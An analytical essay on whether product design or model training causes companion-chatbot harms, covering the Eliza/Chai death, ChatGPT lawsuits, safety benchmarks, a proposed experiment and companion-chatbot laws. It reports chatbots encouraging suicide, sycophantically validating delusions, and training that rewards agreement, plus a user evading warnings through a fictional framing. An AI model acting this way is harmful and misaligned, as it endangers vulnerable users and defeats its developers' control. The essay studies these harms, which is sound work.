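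Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because a filter between the model and the user had blocked it. The rate was 34.2% when the user was growing more agitated, but only 0.8% when the user was planning suicide. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model. Either way, some distressed users got no reply, so adding a guardrail can make a capable model worse.

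*DistressBench* varies the model but keeps the assistant's role the same, so it is useful for comparing models but not companion apps. An accompanying set has 20 longer conversations, each about 40 exchanges, in which human testers tried to elicit violations from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They recorded a violation in 18, most often the model agreeing with a user in crisis.

### Limits that the tests share

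None of these studies followed a real person through a crisis, and none of the tests lasted nearly as long as Pierre's six weeks with Eliza. *Between Help and Harm* took single messages from public datasets, and the others used simulated users. A person in crisis may leave after a cold reply, lie about feeling better or come back the next evening, while a simulated user keeps writing until the test ends. In *DistressBench*, the users' lines are fixed in advance, so the model's replies can't change them.

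Short tests also give the model information that a real user might hold back. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) gave each chatbot every relevant fact in a single long message. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of only 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, and 97% of all their errors were on the side of caution. These results are reassuring about chatbots' judgement when they have the facts, but the study didn't test whether a companion app would ask for them.

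Brewster and colleagues had doctors rate every conversation, but the Singapore study, *CompanionSafe*, *Between Help and Harm* and *DistressBench* used language models as judges, with varying amounts of expert checking. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, built 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases and used GPT-5-mini to judge whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. It rated 37% of the replies harmful, but it was given each exchange without the earlier conversation, so it could miss a reply that was harmful only because of what the user had written before.

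That study also shows why testing more products isn't enough to identify causes. It included Euryale, a model fine-tuned for role play, alongside GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3, but not the Llama model that Euryale's developer had fine-tuned. Any difference between Euryale and the others could therefore come from the role-play tuning, the original model or its age.

### A crossed experiment

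To separate the causes, researchers would have to build companion systems from interchangeable parts and test every combination. One workable version would vary four parts:

| Part | Conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Language model | One base model after fiction tuning; the same base after instruction tuning; the same base after instruction tuning and preference training; a frontier assistant |
| Persona | None; an affectionate companion |
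| Choice of reply | One reply drawn at random; the best of four according to an engagement reward model |
| Guardrail | None; a check on messages and replies that gives a referral and stops the role play |

This gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 systems. The first three models share a base model so that differences between them come from tuning. The researchers would test the effect of size by repeating those conditions with a larger base model from the same family, trained on the same data.

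Write H(m, p) for the share of conversations with serious harm when model m plays persona p, averaged over the other settings. The effect of the persona on that model is

H(m, companion) − H(m, none).

If the persona's effect differs between models, the persona and the model interact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fiction-tuned model causes serious harm in 20% of conversations without a persona and 70% with one, while the frontier model's figures are 5% and 15%. Starting from the fiction-tuned model with a persona, removing the persona lowers harm by 50 points, and switching to the frontier model but keeping the persona lowers it by 55. Doing both lowers it by only 65 points, because each change removes much of the same harm. Comparing only the fiction-tuned model with a persona and the frontier model without one would show the 65-point drop, but not that either change alone would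 have achieved most of it.

The three readings make different predictions. If the design reading is right, the persona, the engagement selector and the guardrail should have large effects on every model. If the narrow alignment reading is right, harm should rise with preference training and be high in the frontier model. If the broad alignment reading is right, all four models, including those without a persona, should do harm at a substantial rate when the guardrail is off.

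At 120 conversations per system, as in the Singapore study, the experiment would need 3,840 conversations, four times as many as that study. Each combination of model and persona would then have 480. If all the conversations were independent, the margin of error for the difference in the persona's effect between two models would be at most about 9 percentage points. They wouldn't be independent, because the same six simulated users would appear repeatedly, so adding users would be better than repeating the same ones.

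The scoring would have to cover both harmful replies and missing help, because a system that returned nothing would look perfectly safe if judges counted only red flags. The judges should also see everything the user sees, including helpline notices outside the chat, and clinicians should check a sample of the transcripts. Some conversations should run over several simulated days with memory switched on. Even the condition without a persona would need checking, because *The Assistant Axis* found that a general model could drift into a companion's role by itself.

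Researchers have already run parts of this design in experiments that changed the prompt, the character or the model, but none of these also varied the guardrail or how the system chose its replies.

Outsiders could run the full version of the test with open models. They couldn't put Character.AI's model into another app or switch off its filter, but companies could make these changes to their own systems. Chai was already comparing versions of its chatbot on randomly chosen users in 2022. Simulated users would make the test safer, since nobody in a real crisis would get the version without a guardrail.

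## What cases with weak models can prove about the cause

Until somebody runs such an experiment, anyone who wants to name the cause has to argue from real cases. The Belgian death looks especially useful because Eliza's model was so weak. The argument would go like this:

1. A chatbot on a weak open model did the same kind of harm that families now attribute to ChatGPT.
2. So the harm does not require the training methods of frontier laboratories.
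3. So product design is the cause.

If the harms are alike, frontier training isn't necessary to produce them. Product design still may not be the cause, because one kind of harm can have several causes, each sufficient on its own.

No published version of the full argument seems to exist. The comments on *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, come closest. One commenter wasn't sure whether the case showed a failure of capability or of alignment. Another wrote that OpenAI's standard techniques were enough to keep ChatGPT from encouraging suicide, and that EleutherAI and Chai had released models without them. A third thought the outcome was predictable for a company that optimises for engagement. The second commenter assumed that ChatGPT was safe, which is much harder to believe after families linked deaths to it in 2025. The law scholar Henry Fraser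 called the Belgian death similar to Sewell Setzer's, but both involved companion apps.

### Are the harms alike?

The best-known case against a general assistant is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it about suicidal thoughts by November. They allege that it gave him information about methods, alienated him from his family and discouraged him from telling his mother. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing.

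OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal for years before he used it, and that he got past its warnings by pretending to ask about a fictional character. Both accounts could be true, since a system can repeatedly refer someone to help and still do harm in its other replies.

The fictional character makes this case more like Eliza's than it first appears. Chai's product was fiction, whereas by both sides' account Raine supplied the fiction himself, and a model that OpenAI had trained not to give self-harm instructions gave them anyway.

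ChatGPT can also take on a companion's manner without a developer assigning it a persona. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) describes the case of Austin Gordon, who died at 40 in October 2025. He began using ChatGPT in early 2023, mostly for silly stories and odd questions. By late 2024, according to his mother's complaint, he called it "Juniper", it called him "Seeker", and it had called itself his digital father.

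| | Pierre and Eliza | Adam Raine and ChatGPT | Austin Gordon and ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of product | Companion app | General assistant | General assistant |
| Persona | Companion character | None assigned | None assigned; names emerged in conversation |
| Safety training | None known | Yes | Yes |
| Length of use | Six weeks | About seven months | More than two and a half years |
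| Source of the conversations | Described by La Libre, last exchange published | Complaint | Complaint and reporting based on it |

*YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) compares Raine's conversations with those of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who also died in 2025. In both, ChatGPT wrote like a caring companion with a body and senses, and the conversations followed a story in which death became beautiful and deserved. The paper suggests that the model's training data contains many relationships of this kind. The treatment of death resembles Eliza's talk of paradise, but the ChatGPT quotations come from lawsuits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers chose them.

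Archiwaranguprok and colleagues list Pierre's death under psychosis but Sewell Setzer's under suicide. On that classification, a closer parallel to Pierre might be Jacob Irwin, a 31-year-old from Wisconsin. His lawyer, Meetali Jain, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (*Social media on steroids*, 2026) that ChatGPT had assured him he had discovered a theory to bend time. He survived, after several involuntary hospital stays. General assistants therefore face allegations involving both psychosis and suicide, so the comparison with companion apps doesn't depend on how Pierre's death is classified.

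Other harms may require a more capable model. Tech Justice Law (2026), the group Jain founded, alleges that ChatGPT led Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, through philosophical conversations over three months until he believed that life was suffering and death was freedom. A model like GPT-J, which can use only about 1,500 words of a conversation at a time, would struggle to sustain such an argument. If the allegation is true, the Chai case can't show that this harm would have happened without a frontier model.

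In each case, the chatbot is said to have gone along with a dangerous belief as the user withdrew from other people. This can happen without frontier training. But Eliza had no known safety training, while ChatGPT had some that apparently failed only part of the time, so the similar harms may have had different causes.

### Several routes to one harm

A crisis harm on a companion app with a weak model proves that such harms don't require a capable model. It doesn't rule out a model's capability as a cause in other cases, and it doesn't show which of the other possible causes led to the harm on that app.

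The same structure applies here. Suppose, as a simplification, that a chatbot contributes to a death when

V and N and (R or T),

where V means that the user is in crisis, N that nothing interrupts the conversation, R that the model continues a dark role, and T that training on approval has taught it to agree. For Eliza, R was probably true and T probably false. If so, T isn't necessary. In a ChatGPT conversation without role play, T could be true and R false. Better training would then have prevented the harm, whatever happened on Chai.

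Ruling out frontier training as the cause does not establish that product design is the cause. In the formula, only N depends entirely on the product, and R is partly a property of language models. The Chai case therefore fits the broad alignment reading at least as well as the design reading.

The reverse argument has the same flaw. ChatGPT had no companion persona, so a persona isn't necessary for harm, but this doesn't show that training caused Pierre's death.

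A better way to identify a cause is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) use two such comparisons in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. They count a companion as harmful if people end up worse off than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. For Pierre, the first comparison requires guessing how the six weeks would have gone without Eliza. The second is a little easier, because we have to judge only whether a referral, or a character that didn't invite him to join it, would have helped.

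Gordon's case allows a rare comparison of two models' replies to the same person. On Valentine's Day 2024 he told ChatGPT that he loved it, and it answered, "I appreciate you too." When he said the same thing in 2025, after GPT-4o had replaced the earlier model, it answered, "I love you too." This suggests that training made the difference. But he had also had a year of intimate conversations with ChatGPT by then, and the lawsuit also blames the memory feature. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both models the same conversation history and sampling each one's reply many times.

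### How many deaths would there be anyway?

Beauchamp told Vice that Chai had 5 million users. At a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 people a year, the number of deaths to expect among them in any six weeks is

5,000,000 × (10 / 100,000) × (6 / 52) ≈ 58.

This rate is close to the world average. *I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched* (Roytburg, 2025) cites the World Health Organization's total of about 720,000 suicides a year, or roughly 9 per 100,000 people. Companion app users may be younger or lonelier than average, so their true rate could be lower or higher.

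Beauchamp didn't say whether the 5 million users were registered or active, and many people who register for an app soon stop using it. With 50,000 active users, the expected number of suicides in six weeks falls to about 0.6, but the chance of at least one is still around 44%. Chai's daily count of conversations in 2022 suggests that it had more active users than that. A suicide among them was therefore likely even if the app had no effect on anyone.

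Altman has made a similar calculation for ChatGPT. He assumed that 10% of the 15,000 people who die by suicide worldwide each week had used ChatGPT, which gives 1,500 people a week, though some of them may not have confided in it. He concluded that the company had probably failed to save those people, which holds it to a more demanding standard than not harming them.

A death alone proves little about the cause, so the chat logs are the main evidence. They also need careful interpretation, because bad replies are not rare. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 69 messages in which people expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. The study concerns people in delusional conversations, so the rates may not apply to ordinary users.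 But if one in five of Chai's 58 expected deaths involved someone who had confided in a bot, and a tenth of those people received encouragement, about one death every six weeks would follow an encouraging reply, even if no reply had ever changed what anyone did.

Chat logs are stronger evidence of a chatbot's role in a death when the user's reasons for dying come from the conversation. Pierre spoke of joining Eliza, a reason he couldn't have had without the chatbot. He might have found another reason, since he had been desperate for a long time. Still, coincidence is a weaker explanation for his death than for the death of a user who had told a chatbot about unrelated troubles.

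A company like Chai cannot feasibly compare deaths directly. Its thirty-day tests had at least 10,000 users in each group, and a group of 10,000 would be expected to have about 0.08 suicides in that time. Each group would need more than four million user-years to give a good chance of detecting a 20% rise in the suicide rate. Researchers therefore have to measure the chatbot's replies and users' states of mind, and infer the effect on deaths from those.

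### Testing the three readings

Each explanation makes predictions about small models, persona changes, safety training and engagement targets. The verdicts below are based on the experiments and cases already described, and several are judgement calls.

| What varies | Design reading | Narrow alignment reading | Broad alignment reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small models without frontier training | They do harm in an unsafe product. Met | They do little harm. Failed | They do harm as well. Met |
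| Persona, with the same model | It changes the harm a great deal. Met for four of six models | It changes the harm little. Failed for four of six models | Some harm remains without a persona. Met |
| Safety training, with the same product | It makes little difference. Probably failed | Models from frontier laboratories still do worst. Failed, except for Grok | It reduces harm but leaves some. Met |
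| Engagement or approval target | Choosing replies for engagement worsens them in a crisis. Untested | Stronger training on approval worsens behaviour. Met for ChatGPT in April 2025 | Much of the harm remains without the target. Untested |

The word "probably" is needed because the models that played the same characters in *CompanionSafe* differed in size and origin as well as safety training. The engagement row has two gaps. Chai never measured welfare, and Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated approval but did not isolate the effect of an engagement target on a companion app.

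The broad reading fits the cases best, partly because its prediction is easy to meet. It predicts that every kind of model will do some harm, but not how much. Its more specific form, which attributes the harm to instruction tuning, does not fit Eliza or Sarai.

Recent evidence on safety training fits the broad reading fairly well. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes a test of eight chatbots on 16 conditions. Most withstood repeated attempts to get around their safeguards on suicide and self-harm, where the same researchers had earlier found few protections. They did much worse on eating disorders, substance use and other conditions, and the newest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek failed 81% of the time on sensitive mental health questions. Companies seem to have improved how their models handle the topics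 that brought lawsuits without fixing whatever makes the models compliant. However, the test doesn't separate the effects of training from those of filters. Grok also did as well as Claude Sonnet here, despite its poor results in the Singapore study, so "safety training" probably isn't a single quantity.

### Who holds each reading

Lawyers are the most prominent proponents of the view that product design causes these harms. Tech Justice Law attributes users' dependence and delusions to ChatGPT's "design defects" and alleges that the company built it to maximise engagement. Jain sees parallels across ChatGPT, Character.AI and smaller platforms. By July 2026, about 250 people had contacted her organisation about such harms, and some described up to 16 hours of use a day at the worst point. People who seek out a lawyer aren't a representative sample, but their accounts show similar patterns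 of use across products built on different models.

Others single out the chatbots' humanlike manner. Axios' *AI's mental health fix* (2025) reports that some industry leaders and observers want companies to stop personifying their chatbots. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* describes how OpenAI partly restored its previous model within 24 hours after users complained about GPT-5's muted tone. This is decent evidence that a company can choose its product's tone and that commercial pressure influences the choice.

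"Design" means more in these lawsuits than in the design reading. The Gordon complaint lists excessive sycophancy alongside humanlike features and memory, and sycophancy comes at least partly from training. Selecting and training a model are also company decisions, so a defender of the design reading could count them as design. That is a good answer to the question of who is responsible, but if "design" includes training, the design reading no longer competes with the alignment readings.

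The eight state lawsuits of October 2026 combine the readings even more openly. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion. Some of the states also want courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share counsel and that their complaints contain large identical passages, so the complaints are not eight independent assessments of the cause. A victory might not settle the cause either. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that the suits rest mainly on consumer protection law and may be decided by whether OpenAI told the truth about its product.

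Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the alignment case in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that models like ChatGPT can explain why it is wrong to flatter a person on the edge of psychosis but flatter them anyway, and that the models kept doing this for months while their makers tried to stop it. They conclude that developers don't get what they train for. Their theory covers any AI trained this way, but their evidence comes from frontier assistants.

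They also answer the base-rate objection, using the example of a man who agrees that flattery inflames psychosis but still flatters his pre-psychotic friends. His behaviour would be bad even if all of those friends would have become ill anyway. This answer works for their own claim, which is about whether developers can control what their systems do, but it doesn't help estimate how many deaths or breakdowns the systems caused.

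The Chai case provides little evidence for or against this argument. GPT-J was too weak to reliably explain right and wrong, and there is no sign that Chai tried to train the behaviour out before Pierre died. A commenter on *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide* quoted a Chai profile that read, "Move fast and break stuff, we write code not papers."

*Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots* (Milmo, 2025) reports an interview in which Soares uses Raine's death in the same way, as a sign of fundamental problems with controlling AI. The best reply from the design side is in the Raines' complaint, which alleges that OpenAI had removed a safeguard that ended such conversations and had told the model to assume users' best intentions. If so, OpenAI had weakened its own protections, and the death is less convincing evidence that it tried to control the model and failed. Soares could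 answer that OpenAI still didn't intend the result. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that companies may eventually suppress the symptoms with patches, so better behaviour in newer models wouldn't refute their deeper claim, which makes it hard to test with chatbots.

Bosco Garcia, Eugene Chua and Harman Brah, two philosophers and a researcher in psychiatry, hold the broad reading. In *LLMs and mental health* (2025), they call the problem "a systemic issue of currently-available LLMs", citing Raine's death and another suicide after chatbot conversations. They think ChatGPT's replies to Raine were typical of the model, because most people who ask for help with a fictional character should get it. In their underlying paper, *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (2025), they argue that some psychiatric patients will interpret ordinary output in unusual ways, and that technical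 fixes can't fully prevent this. OpenAI reports 52% fewer undesired responses about suicide and self-harm in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, but Garcia, Chua and Brah reply that such improvements aren't enough. They would release a therapeutic chatbot to people with mild anxiety first and extend it step by step. An obvious objection is that halving undesired responses is a large gain for a problem that supposedly comes from the architecture.

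*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) falls between the two alignment readings. It calls sycophancy a systemic property of assistants trained with RLHF. That would include small assistants, but it's unclear whether Eliza's model was one of them, because Chai's founders told Vice that they had applied RLHF, while the company's own timeline suggests that reinforcement learning came later.

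Clinicians tend to blame both the product and the user's condition. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) criticises companies for building chatbots to engage and validate people without involving mental health professionals. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre, quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, considers serious cases rare and more likely in people who are already ill. He adds that people with no such history can also get into trouble, typically after hours of continuous use that crowd out sleep, food and human contact. If he is right, time spent with the chatbot should be an important part of the explanation, and both the product and the model's agreeableness could increase it.

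Companies' statements vary with what they are defending. Rialan blamed Chai's own optimisation instead of EleutherAI's model, and his account deserves some credence because it ran against his company's interest. OpenAI told the Bureau that it had improved ChatGPT's training to recognise distress and de-escalate, which treats training as at least part of the remedy. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company responded to the states by pointing out that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average could still include a small number of teenagers who spend many hours a day on it, and those are the users who matter here.

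### Did Chai's system do what its maker wanted?

Someone who rejects both alignment readings could say that Eliza wasn't misaligned. Chai selected replies that kept people talking, and Eliza kept Pierre talking for six weeks. On this view, the system worked as intended but the company's goal was bad, so the remedy is to regulate companies rather than improve the science of training.

Chai did choose the target, as the objection says, but choosing a target that poorly represents what its maker wants is itself an alignment failure. Beauchamp told Vice that the company wanted to "maximize what users get from the app" and to minimise harm. Chai measured whether users kept talking, which was a bad measure of benefit or harm for a man who was planning to join his chatbot in paradise.

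Chai's target was a poor proxy even for revenue, because a user who dies stops sending messages and paying for a subscription. The label covered only the next two messages, so it could reward a reply that kept a user talking but made them more likely to die within the following month.

The closest published source for this answer is the work of Knox and colleagues. Among the possible causes of harmful traits in companions, they list "misaligned optimization objectives", such as engagement, separately from commercial incentives. A company might have honest motives and a bad objective, or the reverse. They also distinguish what people want now from what they want for themselves, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but also wants to quit. Chai's label recorded only what people wanted in the moment. Knox and colleagues present these links as untested hypotheses.

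We also don't know whether the label affected Pierre. If it did, Chai could have corrected the failure by choosing another label. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a harder problem, in which the developer chooses a sensible target and the trained model still pursues something else. The April 2025 ChatGPT update is better evidence of this problem than anything known about Eliza, although there too the company had added users' ratings to the target.

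## Which laws reach a small companion app

A law can correct a bad engagement target or require a helpline only if it applies to the company. Some laws apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and others apply to products people use for companionship. Chai's system of early 2023 would have been below the computation threshold, but it closely fits the definition of a companionship product.

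### Lines drawn by computation

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26. Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/700 of the European threshold and 1/7,000 of the Californian one. That is also below 10^23, the level above which the European Commission's 2025 guidelines normally treat a language model as general-purpose.

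Chai's own training wouldn't have changed this. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a model provider itself only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training computation. For GPT-J, a third is about 5 × 10^21 operations. The fiction used to tune lit-6B, the model that Chai's paper links to, came to two gigabytes, or roughly half a billion tokens. One pass over it takes

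6 × 6.05 billion × 0.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10^19 operations,

about 270 times too few. This cheap step turned a general text predictor into a writer of love stories, so the cost of a modification is a poor guide to how much it matters to users.

Chai's current models may also fall below the European threshold if the company adapted Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B. That model has 22 billion active parameters and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which works out to about 4.8 × 10^24 training operations.

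SB 53 also deals mainly with catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. A single user's suicide would not qualify, even if the model involved were very large.

The higher threshold, 10^26 operations, also misses many strong models. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress, and that Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, adds that the figures include post-training. One reply points out that the strongest Claude models may have used more than 10^26, since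 Anthropic said only "most."

Other researchers have the opposite concern, that the threshold will cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Both concerns are reasonable, because developers are using more computation and also getting more out of it. But neither adjustment would cover a model like Eliza's. A threshold low enough to include GPT-J would also include a great many models that nobody confides in.

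Measuring capability more directly wouldn't help either. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training. GPT-J would also fall far short of any threshold for frontier models on that measure.

This is a weak objection to compute thresholds in general, because their supporters never meant them to cover everything. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends them as a first filter for potentially risky general-purpose models, which regulators would then examine by other means. The objection is stronger against relying on thresholds to protect users of companion apps.

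Some of the AI Act's rules apply regardless of scale. The Act bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm. These bans have applied since February 2025, two years after Pierre's death. To use them against a system like Chai's, a regulator would have to show that the chatbot had materially distorted the user's behaviour, which is close to the causal question that La Libre's excerpts leave unresolved.

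### Lines drawn by use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The bill doesn't mention model size, and Eliza fits its definition. The six weeks of conversation would be good evidence that Eliza could sustain a relationship, though a lawyer for Chai might have argued that the model's input limit was too short for that.

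The statute exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video game characters that can't discuss subjects like self-harm, and voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship. People also use ChatGPT for company, so it probably qualifies for none of these exemptions, and the statute probably covers the general assistants in the later cases too. A broadband and video association called the definition too broad and preferred New York's, according to a California State Assembly analysis of a related bill. New York's law covers systems that hold sustained, personalised conversations simulating a human relationship, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

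California and New York both require a crisis protocol that protects adults as well as children. In California, a companion may not talk to users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. From July 2027, operators must also report their number of referrals each year. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including a referral.

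If Pierre had lived in either state under these laws, Chai would have had to give him at least a referral. The warning that Chai added after his death might have met that requirement. It would have been less likely to satisfy California's requirement for a protocol that prevents harmful content, because the app still produced such content when Vice tested it. However, the statute requires an operator to maintain a protocol and doesn't specify how often it must work.

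Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that only the attorney general can seek penalties in New York, whereas California lets individuals sue. New York's maximum is $15,000 a day, so six weeks without a protocol could cost an operator $630,000, a serious sum for a company of seven people. A Californian plaintiff can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but must have suffered an injury as a result of the violation, so a bereaved family would still have to argue that a referral would have made a difference.

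### Newer laws, mostly for children

Both states passed stricter laws in the autumn of 2026. California's governor signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from July 2027 operators that admit children must assess risks before they release a new companion, and turn off its long-term memory and push notifications by default. Children will get at most an hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from expressing romantic interest in a child, discouraging breaks or using excessive flattery.

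The rule on flattery regulates the app's output, whatever its cause. A company could comply by changing the persona, retraining the model or filtering replies, so the legislature didn't have to decide which explanation of the harm was right.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the bill and that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The bill's text is slightly less strict, since an operator can respond to a credible and imminent threat by connecting the child directly to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. The operator must still try to notify a parent if it knows that the conversations led the child to serious self-harm.

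Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. The deletion would normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacement duties begin in July, so children may have fewer specific protections for six months. The crisis protocol stays in force throughout.

New York's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and prohibits twelve kinds of companion behaviour towards minors. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists flattery, emotional appeals and any suggestion that the chatbot is human or has a relationship with the user among them. This comes close to banning the companion product for anyone under 18. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, which also quotes a policy analyst's concern that the line between ordinary responsiveness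 and prohibited behaviour is unclear. A court could also shut the chatbot down, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

By July 2026, twelve states had some kind of chatbot safety law. Congress has done little. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, so a federal challenge to these laws remains possible.

| Law | What it covers | Would it cover a system like Chai's of 2023? | Position in December 2026 |
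| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Training above 10^25 operations | No | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations | No | In force |
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Yes, including for adults | In force |
| New York, companion law of 2025 | Simulated relationships | Yes, including for adults | In force |
| California, Adam's Law | Companion chatbots, mainly those open to children | Yes, for children | Main duties from July 2027 |
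| New York, law of October 2026 | AI companions used by minors | Yes, for children | From January 2027 |
| Australia, age-restricted material codes | Children's access to harmful material | Yes, for children | Mostly in force since March 2026 |

Pierre was in his thirties, so the laws with the most detailed rules on memory, notifications and flattery would have given him little protection. An operator can also avoid most of Adam's Law by checking ages and excluding children, without changing anything for adults.

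The bill also exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from independent audits until 2032. Chai, which reports $70 million, and Nomi's seven-person maker would both be exempt. A California State Assembly analysis records an industry group's complaint that the bill imposes disproportionate costs on startups, and audits are expensive. But the exemption also means that the apps with the fewest safety staff will get less outside scrutiny than those of larger companies.

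### What happened to small providers in Australia

The best evidence of how small companies react to regulation comes from Australia. Its regulator, eSafety, can require companies to answer questions about safety or face civil penalties, according to its *Responses to transparency notices*. Most of its codes restricting children's access to pornography and to material on self-harm and suicide took effect on 9 March 2026.

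In July 2025, Chub AI began blocking explicit companions in Australia, but users who searched for some of them saw a message that the law restricted the content, followed by "Please use a VPN", a tool that can hide a user's location. On 1 October, it blocked access from the whole country. eSafety links the withdrawal to its dealings with the company, though the block came fifteen days before the formal notice.

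Chai ended free access in Australia but still sells subscriptions there. It told the regulator that free access had stopped as of 8 March 2026, one day before most of the codes began. The timing suggests a connection, though Chai's published statement doesn't give a reason. The paywall will keep out many children, but adults in crisis who pay are no safer unless Chai has also improved how it handles self-harm.

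These changes affected few children. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 people aged 10 to 17, about 1% had ever used Chai and 0.4% had used Chub AI. The Chub AI figure is about eight respondents, so it is very imprecise. No known study has examined whether Australian users became safer, moved to other apps or got around the block. Some may have been upset to lose a companion suddenly, as Replika users were in 2023.

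So regulators can make small providers act, but a company with few users in a country may find it cheaper to leave than to build a crisis protocol. Leaving California is harder, because far more of the company's customers are likely to be there.

Regulators also have to notice small apps. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. It did not send orders to Chai, Replika, Nomi or Chub AI. The orders were part of a study and did not imply wrongdoing. Choosing the largest services makes sense for an inquiry into children's use, but only one of the seven companies, Character.AI, specialized in companions. By contrast, three of the four companies that Australia's eSafety Commissioner questioned were smaller than Character.AI.

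### Who answers for a community's model?

Suppose a laboratory releases an open model, a hobbyist tunes it for romance and uploads it, and a company with seven employees puts it in an app, where a user writes the character. This combination is realistic, because Chub AI ran only community-tuned models and Nomi had seven employees.

Under SB 243, the company is responsible because it makes the chatbot available to users. The statute has no exemption for small firms. eSafety takes the same view in Australia. It accepts that a provider may not know what data an outside model was trained on, but says the provider can still filter messages and replies and remains responsible for doing so.

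The laboratory and the hobbyist have no duties to users under SB 243 unless they offer a companion themselves. An early New York State Senate draft of the state's law on minors defined a chatbot developer, separately from an operator, as anyone who "directly or indirectly" creates an advanced chatbot. The word "indirectly" could have covered the laboratory. But the draft also defined a chatbot as a system that gives ongoing responses to users, and a downloadable file of parameters doesn't do that until someone runs it.

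There is a good case for giving the model's original developer some duties. A laboratory can do safety training once for every app that later uses the model, and it usually has more expertise than a company of seven. The benefit could be large, since unsafe conversations varied elevenfold between models playing the same characters in *CompanionSafe*. Putting all the duties on the operator also assumes that someone there can judge how a model behaves in a crisis, and Chub AI had no safety staff.

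One argument against holding the developer of an open model liable is that it can't see the conversations, add a helpline or withdraw the copies that people have downloaded. The hobbyist's tuning may also remove any safety training the model had. Full liability for every later use could stop small research groups from releasing models, and it would give operators someone else to blame.

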